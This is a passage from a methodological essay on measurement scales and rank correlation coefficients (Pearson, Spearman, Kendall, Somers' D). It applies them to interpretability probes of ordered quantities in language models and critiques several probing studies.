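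The professor consults a statistician, who takes the average of all the numbers that went into the machine and gets 54.3, with a standard deviation of 16.0. The professor protests that nobody can add football numbers. The freshmen's average is 50.3, so the statistician calculates

$$\frac{54.3 - 50.3}{16.0}\times\sqrt{1600} = 10.$$

By Chebyshev's inequality, a ratio this large has a probability below 0.01 in random sampling, whatever the population's distribution. When the professor objects again, the statistician tells him to draw random samples himself. Of a little over a billion random samples from the reshuffled numbers, only two have averages as far from the population average as the freshmen's.

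Lord's story refutes the blanket ban in step 3, because the statistician did arithmetic on nominal numbers and reached a sound conclusion. He told the professor that numbers "don't remember where they came from", and opponents of Stevens, including Gaito (1980) in *Measurement Scales and Statistics*, repeated versions of the line for decades. Gaito pointed out that the mathematics of analysis of variance, a standard method for comparing group means, requires independent, normally distributed errors with equal variance, and includes no condition about scales.

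But the story doesn't show that one can learn about the players by averaging their numbers. Bennett's *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, an early reply, describes an imaginary team on which Bob Smyth wears 2 and Joe Faguda wears 6. If arithmetic on the numbers applied to the players, three Bob Smyths would equal one Joe Faguda, since 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. In a 1959 passage quoted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, Stevens asked whether people who average such numerals are trying to say something about the players.

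Zand Scholten and Borsboom explain why the statistician's conclusion nevertheless makes sense. It is about the machine's bias towards low numbers. If we draw alternately from two machines, the average of the draws lies halfway between the two machines' averages. They use this way of combining machines to prove that the average measures bias on an interval scale, so the statistician's test satisfies Stevens's rule. Their defence requires choosing the property to suit the question, which is much of what Velleman and Wilkinson wanted. Lord also made a concession a year later when, as Zand Scholten and Borsboom report, he wrote that someone who wants an unambiguous conclusion about a merely ordinal property, whatever the scale, should use nonparametric statistics.

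The same reasoning applies to readouts. Suppose a component's average readout is higher on prompts about scientists than on prompts about painters, and a valid test rules out chance. The researcher may conclude that the component responds differently to the two sets of prompts, even if nobody knows what the readout represents. The test alone does not show that the component represents scientists as having more of something, just as a test on the players' numbers does not support a conclusion about the players.

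By 1986 the two camps were closer than their tone suggested. That year, in *Some Issues in the Measurement-Statistics Controversy*, Gaito accepted that measurement matters when researchers plan a study and when they interpret its results, and excluded it only from the calculations in between. Michell wrote of "legitimate inference", which shifts the focus from the calculation to the conclusions drawn from it.

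A statistic that breaks Stevens's rule can still support a valid conclusion about the underlying quantity. In Mayo-Wilson's example, two teams run a race and officials record only finishing positions. Positions lose the time gaps between runners, so they are not a permissible scale for time. But if everyone on one team finishes ahead of everyone on the other, the first team must have the faster average time.

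### Prediction and explanation

Hand thinks the two sides were often answering different questions because they held different theories of measurement. The representational theory allows many equally good sets of numbers for the same objects. In the operational theory, a measurement is whatever number a specified procedure gives, and the procedure defines the attribute being measured. There are no alternative sets of numbers, so conclusions can't depend on an arbitrary choice among them.

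In Hand's example, someone hangs rocks from a spring one at a time and records how far each stretches it. If the numbers represent only which rocks stretch the spring further, comparing the means of two groups generally isn't meaningful. But if the measured attribute is defined as the number this procedure gives, comparing means is fine, and anyone with the same spring can check the result.

This difference corresponds to two kinds of model. A descriptive model summarises or predicts data, while a mechanistic model is supposed to reflect how something works. Hand compares prediction without understanding to driving a car well without knowing how it works. A mechanistic model must meet stricter requirements, because a pattern that appears under only one arbitrary choice of numbers probably isn't part of the mechanism.

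Hand's distinction fits probes well, though he was not writing about neural networks. The linear probe on component B has an average error of about 13 years, while guessing 1940 for everyone would be off by 24 years on average. The probe is useful as a predictor, and the average error is a good description of it. The developer must specify the procedure, including the layer and the prompts, and show that the error stays low for new people. The developer may also take the logarithm of the readouts first if that improves the predictions. Here it raises the R² from 0.74 to 0.97.

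A researcher might also offer the same probe as an account of how the network represents time. Taking logarithms raised R² from 0.74 to 0.97 without changing the network, so the rise can't be evidence that the network's own spacing is more even than it first appeared. Whether logarithms are permissible depends on what the researcher claims. If the claim is only that the component keeps the order of birth years, logarithms are harmless, but neither R² measures whether it does. If the claim is that later layers could recover the year from this readout by multiplying by one constant and adding another, logarithms are not permissible and 0.74 is the figure to report, though only an experiment could show that later layers do recover the year this way.

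D. J. Bartholomew, in the discussion printed with Hand's paper, doubted that the classification would help much, because the theories are easiest to tell apart in physics, where the choice hardly matters, and hardest in the social sciences, where researchers most need help. He also thought that the operational approach settled difficult questions "by fiat". Probing research runs a similar risk, because a paper can present an R² in its results as describing the probe, then in its title as describing the network. Hand's distinction doesn't prevent this, but readers can use it to decide what to check.

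### The rule that survives

Researchers may compute any statistic, but the conclusion they draw from it must remain true under every transformation the scale permits. This test of meaningfulness comes from Adams, Fagot and Robinson (1965). Velleman and Wilkinson similarly recommend analysing the data first, then checking whether the conclusion requires a scale that the data could plausibly have.

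A calculation can sometimes show whether a conclusion depends on the numbers assigned to ordered categories. Hand describes a clinical trial with four ordered responses: none, mild, moderate and severe. One can set none to 0 and severe to 1, then let mild and moderate take every pair of values in between that keeps the order. If the conclusion holds for every pair, it doesn't depend on the coding. Researchers could run the same check when human raters sort a model's answers into a few ordered grades.

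If a paper claims only that components B and C keep the order of birth years, any increasing transformation of either component's readouts is permissible. The claim "B puts all ten pairs of years in the right order" satisfies the rule, because no such transformation can change it. The claim "C follows birth year more closely than B", drawn from an R² of 1 for C and 0.74 for B, does not. We could change C's readouts from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 1, 2, 3, 10 and 30, and B's to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both orders would stay the same, but B would have the higher R².

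## Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation

Few real readouts put every pair of people in the right order, so researchers need to measure how close a readout comes. The three common correlation coefficients all range from −1 to 1, but they reach 1 under different conditions.

Write $x_i$ for the birth year of person $i$ and $y_i$ for the readout. Pearson's coefficient, which is what people usually mean by "correlation", is

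$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

Adding a constant to every readout leaves $r$ unchanged because the formula uses only distances from the average. Multiplying every readout by a positive number also leaves $r$ unchanged because it scales the numerator and denominator equally. The same holds for the years. The permissible transformations of an interval scale therefore don't change Pearson's coefficient, but other increasing functions can. The coefficient equals 1 only if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, which means that differences between readouts are proportional to differences between years for everyone in the sample.

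Spearman's coefficient replaces each value by its rank and then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. If there are no ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between person $i$'s two ranks, this simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Kendall's coefficient compares people two at a time. If $C$ pairs are concordant (the readout and the birth year put them in the same order) and $D$ are discordant, then

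$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients depend only on the order of the values, so they do not change under a strictly increasing function, which is the kind of transformation an ordinal scale permits. Without ties, a value of 1 for either coefficient means that the two variables order every pair in the sample the same way, so the ordinal claim is true of the sample.

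| Readout for people born in 1900, 1920, 1940, 1960, 1980 | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 10, 30 (component B) | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 10, 100, 1000, 10000 | 0.76 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 (logarithms of the row above) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4, 1, 0, 1, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 100 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.2 |

In the second row, the years are evenly spaced, so we can number them 1 to 5. The numerator of Pearson's formula is then 20,988 and the denominator is about 27,626. In the fourth row, the last two people have swapped places, so each is off by one rank. This gives $\sum d_i^2 = 2$, and Spearman's coefficient is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. One of the ten pairs is discordant, so Kendall's coefficient is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$.

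With five evenly spaced years, any set of readouts that keeps the order has a Pearson coefficient above 0.707, so a coefficient of 0.76 is weak evidence of even spacing. The coefficient approaches this lower bound when the first four readouts are nearly equal and the fifth is far above them. For $n$ evenly spaced years the bound is $\sqrt{3/(n+1)}$, which is about 0.17 for a hundred years, so the problem is worst when a study uses few values.

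Labovitz (1970), in *The Assignment of Numbers to Rank Order Categories*, found something similar by experiment. He gave ordered categories many different sets of numbers, including 18 that a computer generated at random, and found negligible error in the Pearson correlations between these scoring systems. He concluded that researchers could treat ordinal variables as interval ones. But if very different spacings correlate almost perfectly with one another, we cannot use a high Pearson coefficient to determine whether a readout's spacing is even.

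The relationship in the fifth row is U-shaped because the readout grows with the distance from 1940 in either direction. All three coefficients are exactly 0, and would be near 0 with a little noise, even though the readout determines how far each person's birth year is from 1940. If the sample included only people born in 1940 or later, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients would both be 1 and Pearson's would be 0.96. A scatter plot of the full sample would show the U.

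In the last row, the readout falls steadily for four people and then jumps to 100 for the fifth. That one value gives a Pearson coefficient of 0.69, although six of the ten pairs are in the wrong order. Replacing the 100 with a million would not change the Spearman or Kendall coefficient. Newson (2002), in *Parameters behind "nonparametric" statistics*, recommends Kendall's coefficient as much more robust to extreme observations than Pearson's. However, a rank coefficient does not show that the readout contains an extreme value, and a researcher may want to know why it does.

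### Stevens's remark on ranks

Most textbooks recommend Spearman's coefficient for ordinal data. Stevens disagreed in his 1946 paper, writing that rank-order correlation assumes equal intervals between successive ranks "and therefore calls for an interval scale".

Stevens was wrong, by his own criterion of invariance, not to count rank-order correlation as an ordinal statistic, since applying an increasing function to the data doesn't change Spearman's coefficient. He seems to have changed his mind later. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces his 1959 table, which lists rank-order correlation in the ordinal row.

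Spearman's correlation does treat the ranks as evenly spaced numbers once they have replaced the readouts. Suppose we scored the five places 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 instead of 1 to 5. Swapping the bottom two people would then give a Pearson correlation of 0.98, while swapping the top two would give 0.28. With ordinary ranks, both swaps give 0.9. Spacing the ranks evenly is therefore a choice about how much each error should count, and it assumes nothing about the spacing of the readouts.

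The choice between Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients can affect which of two readouts looks better. Spearman's formula squares the difference between each item's two ranks, and the sum of those squares is twice the total number of ranks separating the members of discordant pairs, which are pairs that the two rankings order differently. A discordant pair four ranks apart therefore lowers Spearman's coefficient four times as much as a discordant pair of neighbours, while both lower Kendall's coefficient equally.

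| Readout | Discordant pairs | Kendall | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 (component A) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 5, 1, 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.1 |

Kendall's coefficient is higher for the third readout than for the fourth, but Spearman's is lower. The third readout has a Spearman coefficient of 0, even though it keeps four of the five people in perfect order and moves the other from the bottom to the top. A Spearman coefficient of 0 therefore needs careful reading. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses a common description of it, "no monotonic relationship", which could lead readers to miss this kind of order.

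### Which is easier to interpret

For an ordinal claim, Kendall's $\tau$ is easier to interpret. It is the probability that the readout orders two randomly chosen people correctly minus the probability that it orders them wrongly. Without ties, the share of correctly ordered pairs is $(1+\tau)/2$. In Newson's example, two lecturers mark the same exam scripts, and the coefficient between their marks is 0.7. He describes them as 70% more likely to agree than to disagree about which of two scripts is better, but this is easy to misread. The difference is 70 percentage points, so without ties they agree on 85% of pairs and disagree on 15%.

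Newson says that Spearman's coefficient has no such interpretation as a difference between probabilities. It does have one of a sort, but it involves three people. Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data*, give the population value as

$$\rho = 3\,P\big((X_1-X_2)(Y_1-Y_3)>0\big) - 3\,P\big((X_1-X_2)(Y_1-Y_3)<0\big).$$

Spearman's coefficient can be defined using three people drawn at random. We compare the first person's birth year with the second's, and the first person's readout with the third's. The coefficient is three times the difference between how often the two comparisons agree and how often they conflict. We find it hard to think of a claim about a component that this quantity would naturally test.

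Spearman's coefficient became popular partly because it was much easier to calculate by hand, which mattered in 1904. According to a textbook by Kendall and Gibbons that Newson cites, its confidence intervals are less reliable than those for Kendall's coefficient. However, a simple program for Kendall's has to compare every pair, though faster methods based on sorting exist. Kendall's also counts confusing 1900 with 1980 as no worse than confusing 1960 with 1980, so someone who cares mainly about large errors may prefer Spearman's, which gives them more weight. For birth years, weighting errors in years could be better still, because the number of ranks between two people depends on who else is in the sample.

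Kendall's coefficient can also help test whether a third variable explains a correlation. For example, a readout might rise with birth year only because both rise with how often a name appears online. Newson shows that if a third variable explained the whole relationship in this way, its Kendall coefficient with the readout would be at least as large as that of birth year, so a larger coefficient for birth year would rule out that explanation. He applies the argument to 74 cars, whose fuel consumption had a coefficient of 0.69 with weight and 0.59 with engine displacement. Heavier cars therefore seem to use more fuel not only because they have bigger engines. The evidence was thin even with a gap of that size, since the 95 percent confidence interval for half the difference ran from 0.001 to 0.091. The argument also depends on measuring the third variable well, because noise would lower its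 coefficient.

### Ties

Ties are common in studies of networks. Several prompts may be about the same person, and some kinds of neuron output exactly zero for many inputs. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, so it adds nothing to the top of Kendall's formula but still counts at the bottom. The formula above, often called tau-a, then cannot reach 1. Tau-b adjusts for this:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(n_0-n_x)(n_0-n_y)}},$$

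where $n_0 = n(n-1)/2$ is the number of pairs, $n_x$ is the number tied in birth year and $n_y$ the number tied in the readout. For Spearman's coefficient, the usual adjustment is to give tied values the average of the ranks they occupy and then apply Pearson's formula.

Suppose a readout is 1 and 2 for two prompts about people born in 1900, and 3 and 4 for two prompts about people born in 1920. Two of the six pairs are tied in birth year and the other four are concordant. Tau-a is $4/6 = 0.67$, tau-b is $4/\sqrt{4\times 6} = 0.82$ and Spearman's coefficient is 0.89. All three are below 1, although the readout is always higher for the person born later. Tau-b and Spearman's coefficient reach 1 only if the readout is also tied wherever the birth year is, which rarely happens in practice.

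Somers' D is a better choice here. It divides $C - D$ by the number of pairs that differ in birth year, and equals 1 in this example. It excludes pairs with the same birth year, but pairs with different birth years and the same readout still count in the denominator, which pulls the value toward 0. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, $(C-D)/(C+D)$, is too lenient here because it excludes both kinds of tie. For our five birth years, a readout of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 only separates 1980 from the rest, but its gamma is 1. Its Somers' D is 0.4.

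If someone has grouped a continuous attribute into categories, such as decades, they may instead want to estimate the coefficient for the ungrouped values. Agresti (1976), in *The Effect of Category Choice on Some Ordinal Measures of Association*, compared several measures by placing different grids on a bivariate normal distribution. Tau-b was usually closer to its ungrouped value than gamma or three versions of Spearman's coefficient were to theirs. Grouping reduced tau-b's power in tests for an association by an amount that depended strongly on the share of tied pairs.

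*Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* (Arends, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) derives the highest value that Spearman's coefficient can reach, without a correction for ties, when the data contain many exact zeros. If the non-zero values are continuous, this maximum is $1 - p^3$, where $p$ is the larger of the two variables' shares of zeros. The coefficient therefore cannot exceed 0.49 for a neuron that outputs zero on 80 percent of prompts. If tied values receive their average rank and the attribute compared with the neuron has no ties, the maximum rises to $\sqrt{1-p^3}$, or 0.70, and the maximum for Kendall's tau-b is $\sqrt{1-p^2}$, or 0.60.

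In their paper on count data, Arends and colleagues suggest reading a coefficient relative to its ceiling. In one simulation, where 80 percent of each variable's values were extra zeros, the average estimate was 0.35 and the ceiling was 0.40, which they call a strong association. Comparing the estimate with the ceiling is reasonable for judging whether two such variables are as closely related as they could be. But the ordinal claim is that the readout rises whenever the attribute rises. A neuron that outputs zero on 80 percent of prompts leaves 64 percent of pairs tied, so a low coefficient is appropriate for this claim, however well the neuron orders the remaining pairs.

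### Binary targets

A binary attribute, such as whether a person was born after 1940, is the extreme case of tied data. For two binary variables, *Modeling Count Data via Copulas* (2020) gives limits of ±0.5 for Kendall's coefficient and ±0.75 for Spearman's when neither is corrected for ties. Correcting for ties removes these limits. The formula for binary data in *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) reduces Spearman's coefficient to Pearson's computed on zeros and ones, and tau-b gives the same value.

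The more common case pairs a binary attribute with a continuous readout. In a large sample split evenly between the two groups, a readout that separates them perfectly has a tau-b of only 0.71 and a Spearman coefficient of 0.87. If one group makes up a tenth of the sample, these fall to 0.42 and 0.52, although the separation is still perfect. Somers' $D$ is 1 in both cases, and so is AUROC, which equals $(D+1)/2$. Braun, whose thesis studies behaviours with two opposite answers, includes AUROC among the measures of how well a direction separates the two answers. Even a perfect AUROC shows only that one group lies above the other, so the birth years within each group could be in any order.

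The ceilings matter for some structural probes, which look for a mapping of activations that makes distances between words match distances in a graph. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B descriptions such as "x is greater than z" and trained a probe to recover the relations. They used Spearman's coefficient for two scores. The first compared distances under the probe with the number of steps between two items in the graph, and peaked at about 0.80. The second measured how well the probe recovered the type of relation, and peaked at about 0.50 to 0.70. Its target was 1 if a relation held between neighbours, −1 if the reverse held and 0 otherwise.

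These two scores are not comparable. For six variables in a row, if the probe's outputs contain no ties, the highest possible score is about 0.97 for distance but 0.83 for type, because 20 of the 30 ordered pairs have a type target of 0. A probe that placed the variables exactly on a line in the right order would score 0.58 for type, because the direction from one variable to the next is the same as its direction to a variable three places up, while the target is 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second. A type score of 0.50 to 0.70 may therefore reflect a better representation than it appears to. Comparing it with the near-0 scores of randomly initialised networks is more informative than comparing it with 1.

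Diego-Simón and colleagues say that their measure does not assume equal intervals between distances. This is true in that Spearman's coefficient stays the same if the distances are rescaled without changing their order. But Stevens's observation also applies here. In a row of six items, five pairs are one step apart and only one pair is five steps apart. The average ranks for the five distances are 3, 7.5, 11, 13.5 and 15, so the gaps between them shrink from 4.5 to 1.5. How much an error counts therefore depends on how many pairs share each distance.

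### Values below 1

Nobody has established a value below 1 at which a component "encodes the order". A Kendall coefficient of 0.8 for a thousand people with different birth dates means that the readout puts 49,950 pairs in the wrong order. The coefficient could be the same whether the people in each of those pairs were born a few weeks apart, which hardly matters for most purposes, or decades apart, which would make the readout a poor way to sort them.

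The value also depends on which people the researcher includes. Suppose a readout equals the birth year plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of ten years. If the birth years are also normally distributed, Kendall's coefficient is 0.80 when their standard deviation is thirty years and 0.30 when it is five. The component is equally precise in both samples, but it would pass a threshold of 0.5 only in the first.

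A threshold for one coefficient doesn't carry over to another either. When two variables have a joint normal distribution, Greiner's relation gives

$$r = \sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\tau\right),$$

so a Kendall coefficient of 0.5 goes with a Pearson coefficient of 0.71. Newson remarks that converting the lecturers' 0.70 into an "equivalent" Pearson coefficient of 0.89 would impress an audience used to Pearson correlations. The agreement between the lecturers would be no better. Laurencelle (2022), in *Le tau de Kendall et deux variantes*, argues that the two coefficients have distinct properties and that each deserves its own interpretation.

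Small samples add uncertainty. For 17 exam scripts, Newson reports a Kendall coefficient of 0.35 with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.69. When a study ranks only a few values, chance alone can produce a high coefficient. A researcher with a particular use in mind can set a required accuracy, such as correctly ordering 95 percent of pairs of people born at least ten years apart, and report the share of such pairs that the readout orders correctly.

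## Evidence for an ordinal claim

The support a rank correlation gives an ordinal claim depends on how the researcher chose the readout. A researcher who tries many readouts and reports the best will often find a high correlation, even if none of them is related to the attribute. The researcher should therefore fix the readout in advance or test it on items not used to choose it. The readout should preserve the order of individual inputs as well as of averages. It should also recover the order better than the same analysis does on a null model, a system known to lack the claimed structure.

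### Choosing the readout

Besides his small trained networks, Singh studied Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. He gave it the ten digits, the twelve months and a set of size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". He then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. For each layer, he reports the strongest correlation between an item's rank and its position on any of the first three components. The component that tracks order may not be the first, since a model represents more about digits than their order. The token "0" was far from the other digits on the first component, while position on the second correlated with digit order at 0.81.

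Choosing the best of three components makes a strong correlation more likely by chance. Singh's correlation for the twelve months was 0.41. If twelve items are in random order, a given component has a correlation at least this large in absolute value about a fifth of the time, and the best of three does nearly half the time. The 0.81 for digits is much less likely by chance, even as the best of three. But when Singh fitted a probe to nine digits and predicted the rank of the tenth, R² fell below zero in some middle layers. Singh attributes this to the outlying "0".

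A flexible probe can also fit an order that isn't there. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, gave models short texts about several people, with details such as each person's birthplace and current home. A linear probe used the activation at a place name to predict whether the place belonged to the first, second, third or fourth person. It did almost as well when they relabelled the positions 1, 2, 3, 4 as 1, 3, 9, 27 or as 1, 5, 30, 100. They concluded that the model preserves the order of the positions rather than their exact numbers.

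The probe might have done just as well with the labels 3, 1, 4, 2. If the activations form four clusters whose centres don't all lie in one plane, a linear function can assign those centres any four values. Dai and colleagues used random labels as a control, but these break the link between clusters and labels altogether. Reordered labels would be a stronger check because they keep that link and remove only the order. If the clusters were evenly spaced along a single direction, a linear fit to their positions would explain 84 percent of the variance in the labels 1, 3, 9, 27 but none of it in 3, 1, 4, 2. The conclusion may still be right, since their plots show the positions in order, but the relabelling test adds little support.

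### Four ordered quantities in three models

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break the lines of fixed-width text, which requires counting the characters in the current line. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie in order along a twisting curve, mostly within six dimensions. The researchers also split the activations into features, which are directions that are each active on only some inputs. One feature responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to about 45 to 65. A single feature's activation doesn't preserve the order of the counts, because it rises and then falls as the count increases.

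In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) asked whether other models represent other ordered quantities in this way. They used Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, and studied four quantities: the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of Python code, the position of a cell in a table, and the order of magnitude of a number in web text. For each value of a quantity, they averaged the activations of all tokens with that value.

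They then examined what each attention head does to these averages. A head multiplies the activation by a query matrix, and uses the result to decide which tokens to take information from. Bassi and Tomar gave every head three scores:

- The twist score is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the distances separating the averages before the multiplication and the distances after it.
- The alignment score is the share of the variance among the multiplied averages that lies along their first principal component.
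- The ordinality score is the absolute Spearman correlation between the true order of the values and the order of their averages along that component.

Only the last score concerns order. One outlying average can produce a high alignment score by itself, because the first component then runs from the outlier to the other averages. Something like this may have happened with bracket depth, where one component held more than 90 percent of the variance. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, while the average for depth 0 pointed in a different one.

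The twist score also only loosely matches the phenomenon that inspired it. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the curve for the character count until it lines up with the curve for the line width. A pure rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so its twist score would be 0.

| Quantity and its values | Best test score of a probe, range over the three models | Highest twist score in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B | Monotonic features among the top 20 in the two Gemma models |
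|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth, 0–10 | Accuracy 0.53–0.57 | 0.03, 0.06, 0.13 | 4 and 5 |
| Indentation, 0–5 | Accuracy 0.94–0.95 | 0.21, 0.33, 0.80 | 4 and 4 |
| Table row, 0–14 | Accuracy 0.75–0.82 | 0.22, 0.14, 0.24 | 2 and 1 |
| Numeric magnitude, 0–8 | R² 0.54–0.69 | 0.21, 0.29, 0.72 | 0 and 0 |

The probes for table columns were at least 98 percent accurate. The probes for brackets were right on at least 99 percent of the training tokens but only a little over half of the test tokens. Bassi and Tomar suspect that these probes had learned shortcuts from particular bracket characters.

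Qwen3-4B had heads with high twist scores for both indentation and numeric magnitude. Their ordinality scores were at least 0.77 for indentation and at most 0.23 for numeric magnitude. Bassi and Tomar conclude that the indentation heads rearrange the averages but keep their order, while the numeric magnitude heads rearrange them without any ordinal structure.

Bassi and Tomar also found that none of the top 20 features rose or fell steadily with numeric magnitude at any layer they examined in either Gemma model. Heinzerling and Inui did find directions along which birth years and other numbers rose steadily, but they fitted those directions to the numbers, whereas Bassi and Tomar used features extracted without reference to magnitude. A lack of monotonic features doesn't rule out an ordered representation, because features that each respond to a narrow range could still represent an order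 jointly, as in the character count. However, the features Bassi and Tomar examined responded erratically to magnitude.

Finally, Bassi and Tomar tested whether the directions they had found carry the information that probes use. They replaced the part of a token's activation along the top three directions with the same part from a token with a different value. For indentation in Qwen3-4B, this lowered the probe's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.38, while doing the same with three random directions made almost no difference. They report that the effect was more than 28 times that of random directions for every task and model, but their own figures for numeric magnitude in Qwen3-4B, 22.2 and 3.10, give a ratio of only about 7. They say the experiment's main limit is that it shows "informational concentration, not behavioral causality". It measured the effect on the probe's accuracy, not on the model's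 output.

### Six values in random order

With only six indentation levels, an ordinality score of 0.77 could plausibly arise by chance. Of the 720 possible orders, 74 (about 10 percent) have an absolute Spearman correlation of at least 0.77 with the true order, and two have an absolute correlation of exactly 1.

Qwen3-4B has 1,152 attention heads (36 layers of 32). If every head ordered the levels at random, we would expect about 118 heads to score 0.77 or more and about three to score a perfect 1. A researcher who searched all the heads for the most ordinal one would therefore almost certainly find a perfect score by chance.

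Bassi and Tomar selected heads by their twist, so they didn't search in that way. If they had picked five independent heads, all five would reach 0.77 by chance only about once in 87,000 times. But the heads are not independent. All the heads in a layer start from the same six averages, so any order in those averages tends to show up in many heads at once.

For numeric magnitude, a random order of nine values scores 0.23 or less nearly half the time, so the numeric heads look no better than chance. The indentation heads do look better than chance by this standard.

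### Why random order is too weak a comparison

Comparing the observed order with a random one assumes that indentation levels 2 and 3 are no more alike than levels 0 and 5. In real code, lines at levels 2 and 3 resemble each other in many ways unrelated to counting indentation. Their activations will be similar for the same reasons, and that similarity alone can produce a perfect order.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what happens in the extreme case. In a random walk, each point is the previous point plus a random step. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are nearly at right angles to one another, so the walk has no overall direction. Yet they proved that in a long walk the position of point $t$ out of $n$ on the first principal component is proportional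 to

$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi t}{n}\right),$$

which falls steadily from the first point to the last. That component accounts for about 60 percent of the variance. For a walk of only six points, the share is 64 percent and the positions are proportional to 0.97, 0.71, 0.26, −0.26, −0.71 and −0.97. The absolute Spearman correlation is 1. As Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, warn more generally, this kind of analysis optimises particular statistical features of the data, which need not match the most intuitive explanation.

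If the averages for the six indentation levels formed a random walk, we would expect even heads with query matrices unrelated to indentation to have ordinality scores close to 1. A score of 0.77 is lower, so it wouldn't be evidence of anything beyond similarity between neighbouring levels. The low scores for numeric magnitude would become more informative, because they would show that the main direction in those heads doesn't follow even the order that similar neighbours would create.

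A better null model would keep the measured distances between neighbouring averages, draw the directions of the steps at random, and pass the result through the same query matrix. The researcher could then count how often the simulated averages score at least as high on ordinality as the real ones. With six levels, they may nearly always do so. In that case the ordinality score could not distinguish the real averages from the simulated ones, and the researcher would need a different test.

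Leaving out the top level when fitting the direction can help distinguish a direction that tracks indentation from a random walk. If the direction tracks indentation, the readout should keep rising at the omitted level. In a random walk, the last step is nearly at right angles to a direction fitted to the earlier points, so the readout would be about as likely to fall as to rise. Leaving out a middle level wouldn't separate the two cases. In a random walk, a direction fitted without level 3 still puts level 3 between levels 2 and 4, because the steps to and from level 3 both contributed to it. Testing new tokens at the same six levels wouldn't separate them either, since the new averages would be almost the same as the original ones.

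Neuroscientists ran into a similar problem when looking for neurons that represent how much reward an animal expects from each available action. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and were unrelated to the task. A standard test classified 42 percent of them as representing the value of an action, when slightly under 10 percent would have passed if successive trials had been independent. The same test also picked out 42 percent of simulated neurons that did represent such values, so passing it was no evidence that a neuron represented them. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, which defends the existence of neurons that represent action values, accepts the difficulty and explains that neural activity and action values both change slowly, so each is correlated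 with its own recent past. To control for this, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein compared each neuron with behaviour from other sessions, which changes just as slowly but can't have influenced the neuron's activity.

Evidence that a language model represents the order of table rows has the same weakness. Row 10 usually comes later in the text than row 3, so a component that tracks only position in the text will put the rows in order. Tables with rows of very different lengths would help to separate row number from text position.

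### What averages hide

Suppose six levels have average readouts in perfect order, each 0.2 standard deviations above the last, where the standard deviation describes how much readouts vary within a level. With a thousand tokens at each level, the averages would come out in the right order practically every time, and their Spearman correlation would be 1. But if the readouts are normally distributed and we pick one token from each of two adjacent levels, the probability that the readout orders them correctly is

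$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.56,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is barely better than tossing a coin. Even for the lowest and highest levels it is only 76 percent. Over all pairs of tokens from different levels, the readout would be right 63 percent of the time, which corresponds to a Somers' D of 0.25. For 95 percent accuracy on adjacent levels, the averages would have to be 2.3 standard deviations apart.

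Collecting more tokens makes the averages more reliable but doesn't improve the order of the single tokens. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge that their averages could lie along a line even if the underlying tokens do not. Their probes classify single tokens, and an accuracy of 0.94 for indentation shows that the levels are well separated. But a classifier can separate six clusters however they are arranged, as in Dai and colleagues' experiment, so accuracy isn't evidence of order either. Bassi and Tomar don't report the share of pairs of tokens from different levels that the readout orders correctly.

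An average may be the right statistic for a claim about an average. For example, someone comparing how two layers respond overall to indented code may not care about single tokens. The claim that a component keeps the order of indentation levels, however, is about the individual tokens it processes.

### Attributes that run in a circle

January comes before February, and so on to December, which comes before the next January. No assignment of numbers can represent this relation, just as none can represent the circle of answers about Popper, Arendt and Turing. The months can be ordered only after someone chooses a first month, usually January.

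Where we start numbering a cycle can change the sign of a correlation. Suppose a component's readout follows the seasons, with its lowest value in January, its highest in July, and equal values for months equally far from July. If we number the months from January, the readout's Spearman correlation with month number is 0.23. The same readout has a correlation of 0.74 if we number from October and −0.74 if we number from April.

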